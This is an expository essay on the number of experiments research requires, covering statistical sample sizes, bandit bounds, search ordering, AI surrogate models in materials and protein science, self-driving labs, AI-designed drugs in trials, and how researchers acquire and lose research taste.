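Even when researchers have chosen the right experiment, they may need many observations, because chance affects each one. Suppose they want to know whether a treatment improves some outcome by half a standard deviation, and compare a treated group with an untreated one. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With d = 0.5, they need about 63 people per group. An effect half as large requires four times as many, or about 251.

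Cleverer analysis of the same noisy measurements can't remove this requirement, but a less noisy design can lower it. If the researchers halve the noise, for example by using a more precise instrument or trying both treatments on the same people, d doubles to 1 and they need only 16 per group. Prediction can also reduce the noise. If the researchers can predict how each person would do without treatment, with a correlation of 0.7, subtracting the predictable part leaves 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the variance, which lowers the requirement to about 32 per group. Stopping the trial early when the answer becomes clear can also reduce the average number of observations needed.

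Noise also sets a minimum when researchers choose each trial based on earlier results. The standard example is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player repeatedly chooses between machines whose average payouts she doesn't know, and wants to win as much as possible in total. She has to explore to find the best machine, but every play on an inferior one costs her money.

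In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on this cost. It applies to any strategy that does well in the long run whichever machine is best. If Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the player uses inferior machine i in T plays, then for large T its expected value is at least approximately

E[Nᵢ(T)] ≥ ln T / D(pᵢ, p\*).

Here pᵢ and p\* are the payout distributions of machine i and the best machine. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average play on machine i gives that its payouts do not come from p\*. The number of plays on an inferior machine must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of plays, and more plays are needed when the machine is harder to distinguish from the best.

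The same bound applies to medical treatments. If one treatment has a cure rate of a and a better one has a cure rate of b, then D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). For cure rates of 50% and 60%, D is about 0.020. Over 10,000 patients, ln T is 9.2, so about 450 patients must receive the worse treatment. If the worse treatment cures only 30%, the number falls to about 50. These patient counts are approximate because the theorem describes the limit of very many trials.

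A doctor who already knew which treatment was better could give it to everyone. The theorem doesn't cover this strategy because it would do badly if the other treatment were better. She could also do better than the bound if she knew how the options were related, for example that a higher dose is never less effective than a lower one. A result for one dose would then help her judge the others.

### Choosing the order of tests

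When a researcher tests candidates one at a time and needs only one success, she can save tests by trying the candidates most likely to work first. Suppose three candidates have independent chances of success of 50%, 20% and 10%. If she tests them in that order, she runs 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9 tests on average. In the opposite order, she runs 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.62.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order in which to try options that also differ in cost, duration and possible reward. In its model, a searcher pays a fee to open each closed box and see the reward inside, and she may keep only the best reward she finds. Each box has a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make her indifferent between taking it at once and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. She should always open the box with the highest reservation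 price next, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation prices of all the unopened boxes.

If opening a box costs c and immediately yields a reward R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, the box's reservation price is R − c/p. When all the boxes offer the same reward, the searcher should therefore start with the one with the highest probability of success per dollar. In the example with three candidates, if the one with a 50% chance cost six times as much to test as the one with a 10% chance, she should test the less likely one first.

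The rule can give surprising results when rewards differ. Weitzman describes a company considering two research projects, alpha and omega, to make the same product more cheaply. It can use only one of the results, and the interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
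| Expected value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, safer and better on average. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha, whereas if it starts with alpha and gets only 55, it will want to try omega anyway. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, so the better order gains less than 1%. The better order also requires more projects on average, 1.8 instead of 1.5, so the strategy that makes the best use of money doesn't always minimise the number of experiments.

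Weitzman assumes that opening one box gives no information about the others. But researchers often learn most from an experiment whose result bears on many candidates, as when a metallurgist finds a rule for a whole family of alloys. Weitzman expects that such candidates should be tested earlier, other things being equal, but he has no simple rule for that case. His rule also assumes that the searcher opens boxes one at a time and must open a box before taking it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the best order and the best time to stop may change if the searcher can take an unopened box, as the company with two designs could build one without testing it.

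### When better prediction leads to more tests

Better prediction also affects how many tests are worth running, and it can increase the number. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, model a company with N candidates, of which G would succeed if tested. An AI system ranks the candidates, and the one in position r has a probability of success of

p(r) = 1 / (1 + K e^(β(r − G − 1))), with K = (N − G)/G.

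The number β represents the quality of the predictions. If β is zero, every candidate has the same probability of success, G/N. As β increases, candidates at the top of the ranking become more likely to succeed and those at the bottom less likely, until the ranking perfectly separates the G successes from the failures.

In the simplest case, a success is worth the same however many others the company finds. The company should then test every candidate whose chance of success times the value of a success is at least the cost of a test. Suppose 50 of 10,000 candidates would succeed, a success is worth $10 million, and a test costs $1 million. A candidate is then worth testing if its chance of success is at least 10%.

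| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates worth testing | 20 | 35 |
| Total cost of testing | $20 million | $35 million |
| Expected successes | 4.8 | 23.5 |
| Testing cost per success | $4.2 million | $1.5 million |

Better prediction lowers the cost per success by almost two thirds, but the company spends 75% more on tests because more candidates are now worth testing.

The result can be different if the company needs only one success. Suppose it must choose all its tests in advance, each test costs 0.1 of the value of a success, and each of the top candidates has a 30% chance. The first test is worth 0.3 of a success. The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the third and fourth are worth 0.147 and 0.103. A fifth would be worth 0.072, less than it costs, so the company runs four tests and has a 76% chance of at least one success. If better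 prediction finds candidates with a 60% chance, the first two tests are worth 0.6 and 0.24, but a third would be worth 0.096, slightly less than it costs. The company now runs two tests, and its chance of at least one success rises to 84%.

When tests are more expensive, the same improvement can lead to more testing. Suppose a test costs 25% of the value of a success and the best candidates have a 20% chance of succeeding. The company runs no tests. If better prediction finds candidates with a 60% chance, the company runs one. Agrawal and colleagues show more generally that, when one success is enough, better prediction tends to reduce testing if tests are cheap relative to the reward and increase it if they are expensive.

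If the company tests candidates one after another and stops at the first success, better prediction will probably shorten the search. But the company may also continue through candidates it would previously have considered hopeless, which could lengthen the search. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe conditions under which better predictions lead to shorter searches, more successes and higher profits. They add that companies that don't invest heavily in testing capacity may miss some of the gains.

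Poor screening between the prediction and the final test can also limit the benefit of better prediction. Suppose the final test costs 20% of the value of a success and a preliminary screen costs 1%. If the screen makes no errors, the company should screen any candidate with at least a 1.25% chance of success. If the screen wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones, the minimum rises to about 7.4%. The company then doesn't screen many of the unlikely candidates that a better predictor might identify.

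Where companies do test unlikely candidates, better prediction can move some of them up the testing order. Weitzman's formula for a candidate's reservation price is R − c/p. If a test costs $1 million, raising a candidate's chance of success from 2% to 3% increases its reservation price by about $17 million, while raising the chance from 50% to 51% adds only about $39,000. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies with better predictions may therefore pursue riskier candidates and make more radical discoveries.

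In all these cases, the company chooses tests only for their chance of immediate success. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a test result is also data for improving the predictor, and that a company might reasonably test an unpromising candidate where it has little data. Such data can also help other companies, so each company has too little reason to pay for them. Researchers also seldom publish failures, which a predictor needs as much as successes. The supply of data may be one reason the benefits vary so much between fields. In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast biology, which has plenty of data for such tools, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are rare.

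## Simulations and predictive models in place of experiments

Researchers now build predictive models of proteins, crystals and drugs, and use them in place of more expensive experiments. These models mainly make it cheaper to test each candidate. They also reduce the number of real experiments, because researchers take only the most promising candidates into the laboratory. This saves calendar time only if the skipped experiments are slow.

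### The surrogate loop

Suppose a chemist wants a stronger glue and can vary the amounts of five ingredients. She has 200 old recipes with measured strengths. She fits a model to these results, uses it to rank a million untried recipes, then makes the top 20 and measures their strength. She adds the 20 results to her data, refits the model and repeats the process. The tests may produce a better glue, and they also show where the model is wrong. She should also test some recipes where the model is most uncertain, in case it underrates a good glue.

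Google DeepMind ran this loop in GNoME, a search for new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained a neural network on about 69,000 materials to predict a crystal's energy. A crystal should be stable if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. Over six rounds, the team generated more than a billion candidates, filtered them with the network, and checked the best with density functional theory, a much slower simulation of a crystal's electrons. After each round, they added the new energies to the training data. The share of checked crystals that were stable rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end, so the number of slow simulations per stable crystal fell from more than 16 to fewer than 1.3.

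The search added 381,000 crystals to the 48,000 that earlier calculations had found stable. But the slow simulation is itself a substitute for making the crystal, so the loop saved computing time, not laboratory work. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. This confirms some of the predictions but doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

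### Where surrogates go wrong

A surrogate is least reliable outside the range of its data. If the chemist's old recipes contain at most 5% hardener, and more hardener always made the glue stronger, her model may predict a very strong glue at 30%, when that glue would actually crack. Extrapolation can still work. The same physical laws apply to crystals with any number of elements, and GNoME's network learned to make accurate predictions for those with five or more different elements, at least when checked against the slower simulation, even though its first training data had none with more than four.

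A search also tends to find the surrogate's mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100,000 recipes are excellent, and the surrogate rates every recipe correctly except for 100 poor ones that it rates as excellent. Its ratings are 99.9% accurate, and if the chemist checks it on 100 recipes chosen at random, she has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But if she makes the 110 recipes that it rates as excellent, 100 of them will be poor.

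Refitting the model on these failures will correct it if she actually makes the glue. GNoME checked its predictions with another simulation, so any error in that simulation could persist through all six rounds. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, argue that one such error did. Rare-earth metals such as terbium, holmium and thulium are so similar that in a real crystal they are distributed at random over the same positions. The simulation ignores the effects of temperature, so it favours arrangements in which each metal has its own positions. The database then lists a new compound where a chemist would expect a mixed version of a known one.

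Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known types of structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about three quarters of the entries had such a match, the chance of this result would be below 5%. They also counted more than 18,000 compounds of radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Merchant and colleagues, however, report that 84% of their two- and three-element crystals stayed stable in a more accurate simulation. That simulation also leaves out the random mixing, so the result does not answer the main objection.

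### Making the predicted crystals

According to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), proposed crystals now outnumber those that have been made by more than ten to one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tried to make some of the proposed crystals. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed and heated the powders and examined the product with X-rays. If the yield was too low, an algorithm used calculated energies and the results so far to choose another recipe.

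The A-Lab also avoided some experiments by recording which pairs of substances reacted and what they formed. When a new recipe produced the same intermediate substances as an old one, the algorithm could infer the rest of the reaction and skip further tests. This reduced the number of recipes to search by up to 80% for some targets.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and its developers originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with randomly mixed atoms, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's list, and judged that none of the compounds was new. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's developers,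 replied with more data in December 2023. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reduced the count of compounds the A-Lab had successfully made to 36 of 57. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that X-rays alone could not confirm. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They still count a compound with partly mixed atoms as a success, which Leeman and colleagues do not. The corrected result shows that a robot can make many predicted compounds, using recipes learned from the literature for 30 of the 36, but not that the predictions led to unknown materials.

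Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) later applied a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and melted each compound's elements together in an electric arc. Only eight formed the predicted crystal or another ordered arrangement of the same atoms. Three of the eight were already known, and three had never been reported in any form. Most of the other 26 became random mixtures or separated into several substances.

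Extra checks that take little work could have prevented most of these failures. Eleven of the 34 targets were clearly stable in one database, had a low predicted risk of random mixing, and passed a simulation of how their atoms vibrate. All eight successes were among them. Testing only those eleven would have reduced the number of attempts per success from 4.3 to 1.4. But Di Gianluca and colleagues identified these criteria from the same 34 attempts, so the criteria will probably work less well on new targets.

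### Protein structures

Surrogates have been more successful in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists usually find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and recording how it scatters X-rays. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained the system on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. The archive's American branch has estimated that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000, so redoing all the training structures would cost about $17 billion.

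AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could study by experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental structures, measuring errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

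| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Whether a predicted protein structure can replace an experiment depends on its use. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes differ by 2 or 3 Å, can often do without the experiment. A chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket usually needs more precision. For comparison, two experiments on the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.3 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues found that in the parts AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, at least 7% of the side chains, the small groups that stick out from the main chain, clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The parts biologists had singled out as important were wrong just as often. The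 AlphaFold version that Terwilliger's team tested also ignored any other molecules attached to the protein. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, can predict the way many of these molecules attach, but a chemist still has to check the predictions.

Researchers can use the confidence score to decide where an experiment is worth running. In the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% of the amino acids have a score above 90. The share is lower in humans, at 36%, partly because many human proteins have stretches with no fixed shape.

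AlphaFold has also removed a step from many of the experiments that remain. X-ray detectors record how bright the scattered rays are but not how their waves line up, and biologists need both to calculate a structure. If they have a similar structure to start from, they can work out the missing information on a computer. Otherwise they have to do more experiments, for example on crystals with heavy atoms added. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions often serve as the starting structure, even where every structure in the archive had failed. Biologists still have to produce the protein, grow the crystal and collect the X-ray data.

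### Self-driving laboratories

AlphaFold and GNoME needed large archives, but a laboratory can also build a small surrogate, a statistical model fitted to its own results, as it runs experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. Most of these algorithms use Bayesian optimisation. After each result, the surrogate predicts the outcome of every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm uses the predictions and their uncertainties to choose the next setting, commonly the one with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far.

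Suppose the best yield so far is 80%. The model predicts 81% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 78% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and results below 80% count as zero improvement, the expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 3.1 points for B. The algorithm tests B because it might yield much more than 80%, even though it will probably yield less.

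*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles measurements of how many experiments such methods save. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6. A researcher who picks settings at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one in the best 1%. With an acceleration factor of 6, an algorithm would need about 12.

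They also report that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense because a grid with ten values per variable has 100 combinations for two variables and a million for six, so searching without a model soon becomes impractical. But the pattern is less clear when their 33 published figures are sorted into groups.

| Number of variables | Figures | Lowest | Median | Highest |
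|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 2 | 7.4 | 61 |

The figures are hard to compare because they depend on the target and on the reference, which may be random choice, a grid, a person or another algorithm. One team that optimised the toughness of small structures got a factor of 18 when the target was the grid's best result and 56 when it was the algorithm's own best result. The factor of 100 comes from a search simulated with a model built from earlier experiments. The seven figures from new physical experiments have a higher median, 18, but teams may be more willing to publish a comparison that went well. Only 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories made any direct comparison.

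Random choice is also a weak baseline, since no chemist chooses experiments at random. One study in the review compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists who were trying to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists started with knowledge that the algorithm had to acquire by experiment, and their yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was doing better on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

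The advantage over random choice typically peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines, because anyone who tests most of the possibilities will find the good ones in any order. These factors measure only the number of experiments, but the robots also save calendar time because they can work day and night.

### Drug candidates in clinical trials

Companies that design drugs with AI use surrogates to choose and improve molecules, but they still have to test those molecules in people. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of such molecules succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, an article in the trade publication BioSpace, reports that an analysis by the data company PitchBook found the same range, compared with an industry average of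 40–65%. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, 40% succeeded, compared with an average of 29%.

The samples are small, with about two dozen molecules in Phase I and ten in Phase II. If ordinary drugs succeed in Phase II 29% of the time, a group of ten would have about a one in three chance of at least four successes. The Phase II result is therefore weak evidence of any improvement. If the success rates in both phases held up, a company would need about three candidates entering Phase I for each one that passed Phase II, compared with six or seven for the industry.

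Drugs discovered or designed by AI do not yet have a meaningful success rate in Phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval. The software company IntuitionLabs reports in *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) that no such drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026. The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a lung disease. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. IntuitionLabs adds that Insilico registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients in July 2026.

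So far, AI has mainly shortened the work before clinical trials, while the trials still take as long as they did. BioSpace reports that, across 22 candidates, Insilico took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate for preclinical testing, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years.

The 2024 study explains the high Phase I success rate by AI's skill at finding molecules with the general properties a drug needs. This fits better than PitchBook's suggestion that the rate may reflect better choice of targets, the proteins a drug acts on, because better targets should mainly help in Phase II, where the gain is doubtful. Chemists have measured these general properties for very large numbers of molecules, but they have far fewer results on whether acting on a particular protein cures a disease. The laboratory models that stand in for patients also often have the low predictive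 validity that worries Scannell and Bosley.

### The cost of the training data

The cost of a surrogate model includes the experiments needed to train it. Suppose a surrogate reduces the number of tests per success from 200 to 21, as in the earlier example of searching for rare successes. If a company must run 5,000 tests to train the surrogate, it needs 28 successes to make up for them. If the 5,000 results already exist, the company saves tests from the first success. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on existing results because biologists had solved the 170,000 protein structures for their own purposes and made them public.

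A field with few past results therefore gains least from prediction, though it may be the one that most needs exploring. Two earlier studies that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe are consistent with this. In a well-understood family of compounds, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected. None of 15 predicted sulphides and selenides did, and these combined elements that had no known three-element compound. The two groups also differ in other ways, so past knowledge may not fully explain the difference in results.

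When scientists know the laws of a system well enough to simulate it, they can produce training data without experiments, as researchers did for GNoME. A model trained on this data reproduces the simulation's errors, and scientists need experiments to find them. Failed attempts are especially useful for this, and a robotic laboratory can record every one. About 70% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes failed to produce their target, and its algorithm used the failures to choose what to try next.

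## Research taste and how it is learned

Research taste is a researcher's judgement about what to try next. Its quality depends on the past results she has learned from, much as a surrogate model's does. Taste mainly affects the number of experiments. With good taste, she runs fewer that fail or from which she learns nothing new. If she would have run the experiments she avoids one after another, she also saves calendar time.

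### The skills inside taste

Research taste includes several skills, and a person can have some without the others. The broadest is choosing a problem that matters and is solvable with available methods. After choosing a problem, a researcher needs experimental taste to propose experiments, tell the better proposals from the worse, and decide when to give up on an approach. AI Futures (2025), a group that forecasts AI progress, also counts learning from experimental results as part of taste.

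In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut compares proposing experiments to the work of a chef, who has to come up with good recipes, and judging them to the work of a food critic, who only has to tell which ones are good. Suppose a researcher thinks of ten experiments, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with their true value. The best of ten normally distributed candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the experiment she rates highest will on average be 0.4 × 1.54 = 0.62 standard deviations better than her average proposal. Better judgement, with a correlation of 0.65, would raise this to 1.00, as would thinking of 100 experiments instead of ten. A colleague whose average proposal is one standard deviation better would do as well on average by running the first idea that comes to mind.

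The formula also suggests that extra thinking is a weak substitute for taste. With a correlation of 0.4, going from 100 proposals to 1,000 adds 0.29 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.24. Real planning should do better, because a researcher with enough taste to spot a promising proposal can improve it instead of starting again.

Deciding when to stop also depends on taste. Suppose a chemist thinks a new method has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is, each experiment has a 20% chance of success, and a success is worth as much as 20 experiments cost. She should continue as long as the next experiment has at least a 5% chance of succeeding. That chance starts at 10% and falls with every failure, because each one makes the method less likely to be workable. After five failures it is just under 5%, and she should stop. A colleague who started out 80% sure of the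 method would continue until he had failed twelve times. If the method is hopeless, he runs seven more experiments than she does. If it is workable, she has about a 33% chance of giving up too soon, and he has a 7% chance. Both can easily calculate when to stop once they have a starting probability, but they have to rely on taste to estimate it.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Experts often can't explain how they make such judgements. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

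In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, and found that they relied on tacit knowledge. Written descriptions were available, but no laboratory he studied got a laser working from those alone. The ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. The descriptions fell short partly because even the builders did not know which details mattered. Certain wires had to be short, for instance, and a visitor who copied the layout would get this right without being told it mattered.

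Collins's study is about getting equipment to work, which is a different skill from choosing experiments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe a case closer to taste. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how they knew, but researchers identified the signs they were using by questioning them closely about particular cases. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to create a training programme.

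Tacit knowledge can therefore sometimes be written down, though it may take a skilled interviewer to extract it. Sourbut suggests that AI systems could pick up some research taste from laboratory notes and interviews with experts. He adds that people usually learn more by trying to do research than by reading or talking about it.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that it goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition was excellent. They found that they mostly agreed. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which the expert notices something she has seen before and recalls the answer from memory. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns,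 which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only when the situation contains regular, valid clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock picker has plenty of practice but few valid clues, because share prices already reflect public information.

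Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Experience can even make a false intuition seem true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

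James Shanteau reviewed many professions and found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. He put nurses, physicians and auditors on both lists because they were good at some parts of their job and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is normal. A physicist may be very good at predicting whether an apparatus will work but no better than a beginner at predicting which project will matter in ten years.

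Intuition is also unreliable for parts of experimental design. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various experiments. Their intuitive answers broke rules they knew. When a formula exists, as it does for sample size, researchers should use it.

Experts may also judge the same case differently on different days. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests. He then fitted a simple formula for each clinician that predicted their diagnoses from the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same diagnosis for the same scores. Some of an expert's taste may therefore be easier to copy than it seems, at least when she is judging many similar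 cases from the same few facts, though proposals for new research are much less alike.

### Learning taste from research

Research meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better for small decisions than for large ones. A researcher whose experiments take two days each gets about 125 results a year and can learn quickly which designs give clear answers. If her projects take two years each, she sees how only twenty of them turn out in a forty-year career. She should therefore expect to become good at designing experiments long before she becomes good at choosing problems.

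The feedback is also incomplete, because a researcher rarely finds out how the experiments she rejected would have turned out. She may influence the results she does see. If the head of a laboratory gives the projects she believes in to her best people, those projects will tend to succeed, and she may take this as proof of her good taste, much as the doctor took the typhoid cases as proof of his skill.

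Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expect the same problem to affect AI systems. They think coding and running experiments will be easier to automate than choosing which ones to run, because there is more data on coding and it is easier to tell whether code is good.

A trainee can learn faster by getting more feedback or by learning more from each case. An experienced mentor can tell her in a minute that a proposed experiment will probably be inconclusive, which she might otherwise need a month to discover. She learns most if she predicts the mentor's answer beforehand and asks for the reasons whenever her prediction is wrong. She can do the same with published papers by guessing the result before reading it. However, journals publish successes more often than failures, so she will get a distorted picture of what works. Writing down what she expects from each of her own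 experiments also helps, since people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they saw a result coming. Many researchers become confident in their intuitions before those intuitions are any good, and seeing a favourite idea fail is one of the better ways to correct this.

All of this raises what she learns from each experiment. It does not remove the need for somebody to have run the experiments.

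### Taste as a stock that loses value

Sourbut compares research taste to capital that depreciates. A researcher builds it up by seeing how experiments turn out. She loses some as she ages or gets distracted, and some of her intuitions become outdated as the frontier of her field moves. In a fast-moving field such as AI, this can happen very quickly. We can illustrate the idea with a simple equation:

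dS/dt = aE − d·S.

Here S is her stock of taste and dS/dt is the rate at which it changes. E is the number of experiments she observes per year, a is how much taste she gains from each, and d is the rate at which her existing taste loses its value. The equation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a or d, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose she observes 100 experiments a year, gains one unit of taste from each, and loses taste at a rate of 20% a year. Her stock stops growing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

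S = aE/d = 100/0.2 = 500 units.

If she starts with nothing, she has about 316 units of taste after five years and 432 after ten. If she reaches 500 and then spends three years as an administrator, seeing no experiments, her taste falls to about 274. In a field where taste loses its value at 50% a year, it would never exceed 200.

According to this equation, a researcher who sees twice as many experiments ends up with twice as much taste. But experiments are also what moves the frontier. Suppose that d rises in proportion to the number of experiments, so that d = bE, where b is the share of existing taste that each experiment makes outdated. The stock then settles at

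S = aE/(bE) = a/b,

and the number of experiments cancels out. With b = 0.002, researchers who see 100 experiments a year lose taste at 20% a year and settle at 500 units. If they see 200, they lose it at 40% a year and still settle at 500, though they get there in half the time. They can have better taste in the long run only if they learn more from each experiment, which raises a, or if what they learn stays useful further from where they learned it, which lowers b.

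This applies to a field as a whole. A small laboratory that doubles its experiments hardly moves the frontier, so it can nearly double its taste. If every other laboratory doubles its experiments and the small one does not, the small one's taste falls from 500 to 250. More experiments still help the field even when taste stays the same, because researchers who choose equally well and run twice as many experiments should get about twice as many useful results.

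Real fields probably fall between the two versions, because people also forget things when the frontier isn't moving. For example, if d = 0.1 + 0.001E, then 100 experiments a year give 500 units, 200 give 667, and no number of experiments gives more than 1,000.

The equation also shows a limit to learning taste from existing records. Suppose an AI system absorbed everything in the notebooks and memories of today's experts but saw no new experiments. If that taste lost value at 20% a year, half its value would be gone in about three and a half years.

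### Whether taste carries over to other fields

How quickly research taste becomes outdated depends on how far it generalises, and people who change fields provide some evidence of this. If their taste is useful in a distant field, it should also remain useful as their original field advances.

Psychologists who study expertise mostly find that it is narrow. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. They also distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from intelligence, meaning pure reasoning ability.

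The largest study of researchers who change subject is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed millions of scientific papers and patents. They measured how far each paper moved from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the authors had cited before. The further the move, the less impact the new paper tended to have. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5%, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The penalty has grown over the past five decades.

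Researchers may change subject because their old work was going badly, which could make the penalty look larger than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences might explain part of the result. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields, and wanted more attention to the benefits of changing subject.

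The pivot penalty's main weakness as a measure of taste is that a newcomer to a field may also lack the right equipment, technical skills, collaborators, and readers who know her name. The penalty combines the effects of all of these, so it probably overstates how much taste she loses by moving.

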